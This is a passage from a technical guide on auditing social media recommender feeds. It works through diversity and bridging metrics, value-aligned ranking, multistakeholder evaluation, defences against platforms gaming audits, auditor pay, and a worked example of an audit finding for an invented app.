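Suppose an auditor compares three feeds of ten political posts each. Feed A has five left-leaning and five right-leaning posts, and each post pleases 90% of its own side and 10% of the other. Feed B has ten neutral posts, and each pleases 60% of each side. Feed C has eight left-leaning and two right-leaning posts, with the same approval rates as those in Feed A. For the distance measure, a left-leaning and a right-leaning post differ by 1, and two posts of the same kind differ by 0.

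| | Feed A | Feed B | Feed C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1 bit | 0 | 0.72 bits |
| Intra-list distance | 0.56 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Divergence from an 80/20 left-right target | 0.27 | 1 | 0 |
| Divergence from a 50/50 target | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Average bridging score | 10% | 60% | 10% |

Feed A does best on variety, Feed B on approval across groups, and Feed C on matching an 80/20 target. A platform could therefore choose its measure after seeing the results and truthfully report that any of the three did best.

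A feed's entropy depends as much on the categories the auditor chooses as on the formula. Feed B has zero entropy when the auditor sorts its posts by political side. If its ten posts covered ten different topics, sorting by topic would give it 3.32 bits, the maximum for a ten-item feed.

The auditor also has to calculate the bridging score post by post. Each side approves of half the posts in Feed A, so averaging each side's approval over the feed first would give it 50%, close to Feed B's 60%. That would hide that no post in Feed A pleases more than 10% of both sides.

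Order matters too, because people see the top of a feed more often than the bottom. RADio gives the first item a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. If Feed C's two right-leaning posts come last, they get only 7% of the total weight, and its divergence from the 80/20 target rises from 0 to 0.16. If Feed A's left-leaning posts come first, they get 78% of the weight, and its divergence falls to 0.02. In these orders, the evenly split Feed A matches the target better than Feed C, whose posts are split 80/20.

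### Bridging when one side casts most of the votes

Community Notes, the system in which users of X write and rate corrections to posts, uses a more elaborate bridging score. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) gives the formula that predicts how user $u$ will rate note $n$:

$$\hat r(u,n) = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

The average rating is $\mu$, and $i_u$ is how generously the user tends to rate. The term $f_u \cdot f_n$ is the part of a rating that comes from the user and the note sharing a viewpoint. The remainder, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness regardless of viewpoint, and X uses it to decide whether to show the note.

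An auditor could score posts in the same way. Suppose 80% of raters lean left and 20% lean right, and a left-leaning post from Feed A gets approval from 90% of the left and 10% of the right. Its average approval is 74%, which beats a neutral post from Feed B with 60%. The bridging formula attributes 40 points of the left's approval, and 40 points of the right's disapproval, to the raters' viewpoints and removes them. The left-leaning post then scores 50% and the neutral post still scores 60%, so the neutral post ranks higher. Contributors to Community Notes became less divided after X introduced the bridging algorithm, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026).

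A platform without ratings from both sides may estimate them. For the Diverse Approval ranker in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues counted a post as bridging only if a language model rated it at least 3 for both the average Republican and the average Democrat. The model's ratings for an average Republican may differ from those of many real Republicans, so an auditor should ask a sample of people from each party to rate the same posts. The choice of groups also matters, because a post that pleases both parties could still insult a religious minority with members in each.

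### Choosing the target

The three-feed table shows that changing the target from 80/20 to 50/50 makes Feed A the best match instead of Feed C. An auditor could take the target from at least four places.

The first possible target is the mix of available content. If 60% of the political posts the system could have shown lean right, 60% of the political posts it does show should too. This is the fairest test of what the ranking adds, but a feed could pass it even if the available posts left out a whole section of society. The second target is the population's mix of views, so a party with 20% of the voters would get 20% of the political posts. The third is equal space for each view, however many people hold it.

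The fourth is a theory of what news is for in a democracy. *Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) uses four such theories set out by its co-author Natali Helberger and explains what each implies for the mix of viewpoints.

| Theory | What the feed should do | Target for viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Follow each reader's interests, even if those are cat videos | None |
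| Participatory | Tell citizens what they need to know to take part | Each view in proportion to its support |
| Deliberative | Set rival views side by side in a calm tone | Equal space |
| Critical | Bring forward people who usually go unheard | Most space for the least-heard views |

In a country where 80% of people lean left, the participatory theory favours Feed C and the deliberative theory favours Feed A. The critical theory would favour mostly right-leaning posts if right-leaning people were the ones who went unheard, but it could equally favour posts from a third group that none of the feeds includes.

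Statistics can't settle which target is right. Data can show that 5% of people hold a view, but not whether that view deserves 5% of the places in a feed, an equal share or more. Proportional space may also do little for a small group. If a system filled ten-item feeds at random in proportion to support, about 60% of them would contain nothing from the 5%. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) notes that a RADio score has no inherent interpretation as good or bad. A high score shows only that the feed is far from the chosen target.

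The auditor should start from the platform's own words. "We reflect the country" implies a target that matches the population, while "we give every side a hearing" is closer to equal representation. If the words fit several targets, the auditor can report the result for each. *D-RDW* (2025), which tests a news recommender, prints its chosen target values alongside its results, so readers can see what the scores are measured against. Vrijenhoek's *RADio-* provides simplified code for the calculations.

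Chance also produces divergence in a short feed. If a system draws ten posts at random from a pool split equally between left and right, the average divergence from 50/50 is about 0.11. When Vrijenhoek and colleagues tested RADio on data from MSN News, random selection diverged by 0.26 in its mentions of political parties and politicians, compared with 0.12 to 0.14 for four trained recommenders. An auditor should therefore compare a platform's score with that of random feeds of the same length, not with zero.

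Pooling everyone's feeds would remove most of this chance variation, but it could hide a serious failure. If half of all users saw only left-leaning posts and the other half only right-leaning ones, the pooled feed would match a 50/50 target. RADio has a separate measure for this, called fragmentation, which compares the feeds of pairs of users.

### Ranking by each user's own values

A platform could avoid choosing one target for everyone by letting each user choose. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built such a system for X using Schwartz's 19 basic values. The language model GPT-4o scores each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it supports each value. The user gives each value a weight from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more), and the system ranks posts by

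$$s_i = \sum_v w_v \, r_{i,v}$$

where $w_v$ is the user's weight on value $v$ and $r_{i,v}$ is post $i$'s score for it. Suppose a post about neighbours repairing a roof scores 6 for caring and 2 for achievement, and a post about a promotion scores 0 and 6. A user with weights of 1 on caring and −0.5 on achievement gives them 5 and −3, so the roof comes first. A user with weights of 0.25 and 1 gives them 3.5 and 6, so the promotion does.

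Two experiments tested whether people could recognise a feed re-ranked by their values. In the first, 141 US users of X answered a 57-question survey about their values. The researchers re-ranked posts from each person's own feed by one of that person's top values and showed the result next to X's order, without labels. Participants picked out the re-ranked feed in 76.1% of trials. In the second, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed one slider recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who changed more than one.

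These figures overstate recognition, because people who can't tell the feeds apart will still guess correctly half the time. If everyone either recognised the feed or guessed, true recognition was about 52% in the first experiment. In the second, it was about 45% with one slider and 23% with several. People with several priorities, probably most people, would often not notice the controls' effect. Recognition also doesn't show that people preferred the new feed or were better off with it, and each person used the system only once.

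The order that users chose had almost no relation to X's, with an average rank correlation of 0.06. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current ranking doesn't reflect the values users want to see. That is fair for the order of the posts, but X had already selected the 200 or so posts each person could get, and that selection may have reflected users' values better or worse than the order did.

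Re-ranking increased the average expression of all 19 values in the feed, because it favoured posts that expressed any value. If a platform reports that a new control increased "caring" content, the auditor should check whether content expressing the other values increased just as much.

Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, offer users a longer list of values. They collected 145 values from six lists, including the one by Stray and colleagues, then reduced them to 78 by removing those that a single post can't express and merging those that usually appeared together. Ten of the twelve people who tried both the full list and one of the original lists preferred the full list. In an experiment with 257 people, those who had only the list that "equality" came from gave it an average weight of 0.50, compared with 0.07 among those who had all 78 values, possibly because the second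 group could choose closer matches such as "tolerance".

One of the values they removed was "diversity of content", because nobody can tell from one post whether a feed is diverse. A system that scores posts one at a time can serve many kinds of people and still give each of them a narrow feed. Both research teams worry about this because values correlate with politics. If conservatives choose tradition and liberals choose equality, each side may filter out the other without meaning to. Ranking Twitter posts by users' stated preferences had a similar effect in simulation.

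Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far users can move a value from what is normal across the platform. If posts about tradition made up between 3% and 20% of nearly everyone's feed, a user who tried to remove them would still see 3%. This protects the range of views but overrides what the user asked for. A platform that promises both user control and a range of views would have to say which takes priority.

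An auditor should also check whether the controls work equally well for people with unusual values. Alexandria only re-ranks about 70 posts that X has already selected, so it can't help someone if none of those posts reflect their values. The auditor can compare how well feeds match the values of people with common priorities and people with rare ones.

### Groups that averages hide

Suppose the three feeds go to an audience that is 80% left-leaning and 20% right-leaning. The table shows how many of the posts each group approves of.

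| | Left-leaning readers | Right-leaning readers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Feed B | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Feed C | 74% | 26% | 64% |

Feed C has the highest average because the larger group's satisfaction outweighs the smaller group's. A platform that launched changes based on average approval would therefore choose it, even though right-leaning readers dislike about three quarters of what it shows them.

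*De-centering the (Traditional) User* sets out a method for finding such groups, called *multistakeholder evaluation*. The evaluator identifies everyone the recommender affects, asks them what they value and chooses measures for those values. The people concerned then check whether the measures represent their goals. Besides users and the platform, they include:

- providers, such as musicians
- people upstream of them, such as songwriters who earn royalties
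- people downstream of users, such as children whose teachers choose recommended books
- third parties, such as regulators

The paper works through a measure for musicians who want to build an audience. It divides the number of new listeners who finished a recommended song by the number of regular listeners the musician already has. Suppose a star with a million regular listeners gains 100,000 new ones, a ratio of 0.10, while a hundred lesser-known musicians with 200 regular listeners each gain two, a ratio of 0.01. Pooling the listeners of all 101 musicians gives 0.098, so the service appears to build audiences well although it does little for 100 of them.

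The paper describes several ways to combine the measures into one overall verdict. One is a weighted sum, which would let gains for a large group make up for losses to a small one. Another is to turn some measures into minimum requirements. An auditor testing a promise to serve everyone should usually prefer minimums, such as at least 40% approval in every group. Feeds A and B would pass that test and Feed C would fail. The groups should include some that cut across politics, such as people who use a minority language.

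Fair reach is easier to test when two people post the same thing. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) examined 64,853 sets of posts with identical text across 250 custom feeds on the social network Bluesky. In 33% of the sets, a feed showed one copy and left out another. Authors whom a feed had never shown before ranked lower by 0.061 in reciprocal rank (1 divided by a post's position), equivalent to a drop from fifth place to about seventh.

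The gap is good evidence that who posts affects what people see, but it doesn't prove the feed is unfair. A platform may have good reason to favour authors with a record of useful posts, and some duplicates are probably spam. A platform that promises newcomers an equal chance would still have to explain the gap.

### False balance, blandness and mislabelled views

Giving both sides equal space can mislead people when one side is factually wrong. A feed that gave half its places to claims that vaccines cause autism would score well on entropy and match a 50/50 target exactly. The auditor can reduce this by checking facts first and applying the balance target only to disputes about values or policy. Somebody still has to decide which disputes those are, so the auditor should publish the list along with the target.

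Bridging has the opposite weakness, because it can reward posts that offend nobody. In 1900, a post demanding votes for women would have scored poorly on bridging. According to Vrijenhoek and colleagues, critical theorists worry that calm, consensus-seeking news plays down conflict and hides inequality by emphasising reason and tolerance. Feed B may be pleasant to read and still leave out a strike or a police shooting because people disagree about it. An auditor can test for this by listing the month's most disputed public issues and comparing how often they appear with and without the bridging rule. If they nearly disappear with the rule on, the platform has reduced disagreement in the feed by avoiding those issues.

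All these measures also depend on labels, and labels for viewpoints are often crude. RADio's test on news data counted a person as a minority voice if they had no Wikipedia page. That rule would include a wealthy dentist without a page and exclude a famous novelist from a persecuted minority. The divergence formula also treats two neighbouring left-wing parties as no more alike than the far left and the far right.

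Even a fairly accurate classifier can reverse a result. Suppose it identifies left-leaning and right-leaning posts correctly 80% of the time. A feed with no right-leaning posts at all would appear to be 80% left and 20% right, a perfect match for the 80/20 target. Feed C, which really is 80/20, would appear to be 68/32, with a divergence of 0.12. To correct the shares, the auditor can have people from both sides label a sample of posts by hand, then apply the formula used earlier for harmful content. If the two sides often disagree about which posts are neutral, the auditor should calculate the scores separately with each side's labels and report both.

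## Protect the audit from gaming and write up the finding

In 2024, Japanese regulators were searching Meta's Ad Library, a public database of adverts on Facebook and Instagram, to judge how well the company was dealing with scams. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan were searching for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the adverts that looked fraudulent. A Reuters investigation of internal documents, published in Carrier Management (2025), reports that the aim was to make problem adverts "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". After a few months, staff were finding fewer than 100 such adverts a week, and none in the last four days of the effort.

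Meta replied that it had removed these adverts from its platforms as well as from the library, so users saw fewer scams too. That is true of the adverts it deleted, but once Meta was removing the scams that regulators' searches would find, regulators could no longer use those searches to estimate how many remained under other search terms.

Goodhart's law therefore applies to audits as well as to rankings. Suppose an auditor measures how many diet videos the invented app recommends. The app could improve its result in several ways while users saw as many as before:

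- **Labels:** it moves diet videos into "fitness", a category the auditor doesn't count.
- **Wording:** it shows the copy of a video whose caption the auditor's classifier doesn't recognise.
- **Samples:** it cleans up the feeds of accounts that look like test accounts.
- **Timing:** it turns on a stricter filter for the month of the audit.

Engineers can game an audit without planning to deceive anyone. If their job is to lower a number, they may find that changing captions is the quickest way to do it.

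### Score equivalent content together

Burnat and Davidson offer a mathematical solution to the wording problem. In their model, the auditor gives every version of a post or video a harm score from 0 to 1. The platform passes if the average score of its recommendations is at most 0.20.

The auditor first lists changes that shouldn't affect how harmful an item is, such as a new thumbnail, caption or paraphrase. People then judge whether pairs of versions mean the same thing, and the auditor groups equivalent versions into one class. In one of the paper's examples, four sentences that use different verbs to express hatred of women form a class.

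Scoring each version of an item separately is easy to game, because a classifier can give two equivalent versions very different scores. Burnat and Davidson's main example has four harmless items, with scores from 0.05 to 0.14, and three harmful items that each come in two versions.

| Harmful item | Score of the original | Score of the altered version | Repaired score for both |
|---|---|---|---|
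| First | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Second | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Third | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.90 |

A platform that recommended only the altered version of the first item would have an average score of 0.15 and pass the audit, even though every recommendation was harmful.

The repair gives each version the highest score in its class, so switching captions no longer changes the result. It also lets the auditor work out how much harmful content a platform could show and still pass. After the repair, every harmful recommendation scores at least 0.85. If a share $H$ of recommendations is harmful, the average score $M$ must be at least $0.85H$. In general,

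$$H \le \frac{M}{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is the lowest score that any harmful item can have. With a limit of 0.20, harmful exposure can't exceed 0.20/0.85, or 0.235. If the auditor scores versions separately, $\alpha$ is 0.10 and the bound is 2.0. A share can't be larger than 1 anyway, so that bound says nothing.

When Burnat and Davidson calculated the most engaging feed that would pass, 7.4% of its recommendations were harmful with the repaired metric and 100% with the original. The 7.4% is well below the bound because the harmless items also have scores, which use up part of the limit. Across 500 randomly generated catalogues, the averages were 11.6% and 100%.

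Giving each class its average score would also defeat the caption trick, but would raise the bound to 0.421. Burnat and Davidson prove that an auditor must give a whole class at least its highest score to avoid rating any version as safer than the classifier did.

These tests use made-up scores and engagement figures, and nobody has yet tried the repair on a real platform. The proof assumes that the auditor fixed the classes in advance and labelled each one correctly, and that every version in a class is equally harmful. It doesn't cover platforms that invent new kinds of rewording, or errors in the auditor's sample. It also can't help with a harmful class that the classifier misses in every version. If the highest score in such a class were 0.05, the bound would be 4, so the auditor should report that class separately.

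Labelling errors loosen the bound by the size of the error. With an $\alpha$ of 0.90 and up to an 18% chance that the label on any given version is wrong, the bound is 0.20/0.90 + 0.18, or about 0.40. The 18% has to be the highest chance of error for any single version rather than an average, because the platform could recommend mainly the versions that the auditor had mislabelled. Having three people check each of 20 versions takes about an hour of work in total, which is little work for one class but a lot for thousands.

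The method can also group items that differ in an important way, because it puts A and C together whenever A resembles B and B resembles C. A video about recovering from an eating disorder could get the same score as one that encourages eating disorders, and the platform would have a reason to hide both. Auditors can reduce this risk by publishing results for a stricter grouping alongside the main results.

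### Keep the platform from recognising the test

The class-maximum repair works even if the platform knows the rules, but the auditor still has to see what ordinary users see. A platform that recognises an audit can give the auditor different answers. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculate how few answers the platform would need to change.

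Suppose an auditor submits 400 posts to a platform's test system, half by newcomers and half by established authors, and asks which ones the system would recommend. If the gap between the two groups' recommendation rates is 1 percentage point over the permitted limit, the platform can hide the excess by changing two answers, while an excess of 10 points would require changing 20.

The auditor can catch some of this by including check items, whose true answers are already known from ordinary accounts. The chance that the platform alters at least one of them is

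$$1-\left(1-\frac{qm}{n}\right)^k$$

where $n$ is the number of answers, $m$ the number altered, $k$ the number of check items and $q$ the chance that the platform can't tell a check item from the rest. If the platform can't recognise any of them, 50 check items have a 92% chance of exposing 20 altered answers but only a 22% chance of exposing two. If it recognises half, the 92% falls to 72%.

Godinot and colleagues propose making the platform answer a much larger set of questions, then using encryption to hide which answers the auditor reads. The platform would have to falsify many more answers to be confident of passing. This adds little work for the auditor, but it needs a regulator who can make the platform take part.

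**Auditor-held test sets.** *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge (2025)* proves that if a platform knows what data the auditor will judge it against, it can always present a model that passes, as long as any model could. This seems to conflict with publishing the audit plan in advance, but the auditor can mostly avoid the problem by publishing the readings, measures and thresholds while withholding the test items, accounts and dates. A third party can hold a sealed copy of the withheld material until the audit is over, so that nobody can accuse the auditor of changing it later. The auditor needs new items for each round, which makes it harder to compare results from one year to the next.

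**Unannounced samples** make it difficult for a platform to behave well only during the audit. The auditor can collect feeds from volunteers on random days throughout the year, although this costs more than a single month of collection. Auditors hired under the Digital Services Act can't audit in secret, but they can hide what they will check. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the rules for these audits, requires auditors to choose their samples without interference from the platform. It also counts errors in a platform's test environment as misstatements, so auditors should repeat some of their tests on live feeds.

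**Several independent measures** are harder to game than one. A new caption can make a classifier mislabel a post, but it won't change how people answer a survey about what they saw. The measures should also cover places outside the one being audited. When Taiwan made platforms verify advertisers' identities, Meta's own analyses found that fraudulent adverts fell there but that its systems showed them more often in other countries. An auditor who looked only at Taiwan would have counted the whole fall as an improvement. Adding measures costs more money. The measures will also sometimes disagree, so the plan should state what the auditor will conclude if they do.

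**Fixing the software version** prevents the system from changing during a test. Godinot and colleagues cite the 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook, during which the algorithm changed without notice. A platform can keep test users on one version, but they will miss any safety fixes released in the meantime. If that is too risky, the auditor can ask for a dated log of every change and analyse the periods between changes separately.

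Repeat audits show whether an improvement lasts after the auditor leaves. They also catch ordinary changes to the platform, which can happen quickly. *Beyond the Checkbox* notes that a TikTok feature explaining its recommendations disappeared between the research and the write-up. A repeat audit costs nearly as much as the original, so an auditor with little money can limit repeats to the tests that the platform narrowly passed and those it could most easily game.

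### Separate the auditor's pay from the result

The best evidence on auditors' pay comes from factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system in which the regulator's partners assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a fifth of the readings without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

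Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limits. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more accurately under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

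Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so their results don't isolate the effect of pay. A full audit cost 40,000 rupees but the old fee averaged only 24,000, so some of the false readings may have come from auditors who couldn't afford to do the tests. The new fee of 45,000 rupees covered the full cost.

Platforms covered by the Digital Services Act also choose and pay their auditors, and X replaced the one firm that had criticised its risk assessment. A regulator could instead collect a fee from every platform, assign auditors from a list of qualified firms and have another team repeat some of the tests. This would cost more, and few firms may have the necessary skills. Nobody has tested this arrangement on platforms, but the conflict of interest is much the same as in Gujarat.

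### What to record for each claim

The format of a report can also discourage honesty. *Beyond the Checkbox* compares first-round audits under the Digital Services Act and finds that TikTok got negative conclusions where the auditor admitted the limits of its tests. YouTube's auditor wrote that it had "validated with reasonable accuracy" how YouTube tells minors from adults, but it gave no method or accuracy figure, and its conclusion was positive.

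The Commission's rules allow three conclusions on each obligation: "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative". A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor who can't reach any of the three must explain why. Auditors must base their criteria on the platform's own benchmarks. If a platform meets a benchmark that the auditor considers too weak, the conclusion is still "positive with comments".

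A specification audit should therefore report each claim separately, with:

- the evidence at each level, from the stated value to the launch metric
- the access that the evidence depended on
- the margin of error and any doubts that it doesn't cover
- the other explanations, and whether the auditor could rule them out
- a verdict

The verdict is *supported* if the claim passed a test it could have failed, and *contradicted* if the refuting result occurred. It is *untestable* if the claim is too vague or the auditor couldn't get the necessary records. It is *undecided* if the margin of error includes the threshold.

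Many claims will be untestable from public documents. Liberties and EPD, two European civil society groups, reviewed the second round of risk reports under the Digital Services Act and found no baseline metrics, amplification rates or counterfactual analysis. The companies may hold such figures privately, so an auditor should request them before giving a verdict. If a company refuses, the auditor should name the missing record in the finding, because readers may otherwise take "untestable" to mean that the auditor found nothing wrong.

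### A completed finding

Suppose the invented app promises "time well spent" and "a feed full of variety". The auditor tests these as claims about well-being and variety. Above the table in the finding, the auditor would give the code version, the test dates and a one-sentence summary of each verdict.

| | Well-being | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, fixed in advance | The next day, viewers are glad they watched | One topic seldom takes over a feed |
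| Refuting result | A workable alternative ranking raises the share of glad answers by more than 10 points | For more than 5% of users, one topic fills over half of 100 consecutive videos |
| Company's definition | None in writing | None in writing |
| Proxy | Minutes watched. Viewers were glad of 41% of the videos in the longest-watched quarter and 46% of the rest | None |
| Training label | Minutes include autoplay | None |
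| Ranking weights | 1 per minute, 2 for a like, 5 for a share, nothing for the company's survey on regret | None for variety |
| Later adjustments | A boost for live streams, the same in both test groups | No two videos in a row by one creator, which doesn't limit topics |
| Launch metric | Total watch time over two weeks | The same |
| Outcome | 45% glad with the current ranking, 65% with the alternative | One topic took over the feeds of 72 of 600 volunteers (12%) |
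| Access | Code, weights and a four-week experiment on 4,000 randomly chosen users | Code and viewing histories donated by volunteers |
| Uncertainty | The gap is 20 points, give or take 3. Effects after four weeks are unknown | The margin is 2.6 points, but volunteers may not be typical |
| Rival explanations | Poor predictions: ruled out, since the better feed scores lower even on what users did (45 points against 48.5). Novelty: not ruled out | Users wanted one topic: unlikely for most, since 51 of the 72 had pressed "not interested" on it |
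| Verdict | Contradicted | Contradicted for the volunteers, untestable for all users until the company releases totals |
| Type of failure | Poor proxy and wrong objective | A value nobody measured |
| Remedy | Stop counting autoplay, rank by predicted survey answers and use the survey in launch decisions | Define variety, measure it for all users, then set a limit on repetition |

The two verdicts differ in scope because only the experiment used a random sample of the app's users.

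The auditor should send the finding to the company before publishing it, and include the company's reply in the published report. The company might point to a definition of variety that the auditor had missed, or show that the 72 volunteers were all in the same experiment. The auditor should remove any test items it plans to use again from the copy it sends.

### Match the remedy to the failure

A feed can break the same promise for different reasons, and a remedy for one can be useless or harmful for another.

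| Failure | Example in the invented app | How the auditor recognises it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Likes are good evidence that people are glad, but minutes outweigh them | Other weights on the same recorded behaviour would put the better feed first | Change the weights and the launch metric |
| Poor proxy | A video left playing beside a sleeping user counts as a success | People's answers don't improve as the measure rises | Redefine or replace the measure, then test it again |
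| Prediction error | The model overestimates how much new users will like celebrity videos | Predictions differ from what users go on to do, and the better feed scores higher on their real behaviour | Improve the model or its training data, and check retrieval |
| A value nobody measured | No team counts how often one topic takes over a feed | The value is missing from the objective, the monitoring and the launch tests | Define the value and measure it before choosing any weight |

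The experiment on well-being shows how to test for a wrong objective. Per visit, the alternative ranking produced 10 fewer minutes of viewing than the current one, but 2 more likes and 0.5 more shares. If the weight on likes were above 3.75 instead of 2, the alternative would score higher. The company could therefore use behaviour it already records to distinguish the better feed from the worse one, though it would still have to test what a feed with the new weight shows people.

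The finding lists two failures for well-being because changing the weight on likes wouldn't make minutes a better proxy. Better predictions wouldn't help either, because an app that predicted minutes more accurately would get better at finding car-crash videos that people watch and regret.

Variety needs a different approach, because the company has nothing yet to reweight or predict. If it set a limit on repetition straight away, it couldn't tell whether the limit was too loose to matter or so strict that it hid videos people wanted. It would also have no earlier figures to compare the results with.

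The Commission's rules require any operational recommendations to be specific to each obligation and to include a recommended timeframe. In a specification audit, the auditor can also state what result would show that the remedy worked. For well-being, the auditor might require the share of glad answers to rise by at least 10 percentage points within six months, compared with a holdout group on the old ranking. The survey should use a question that the company hasn't used to train its model, and the auditor should choose the survey dates without telling the company.
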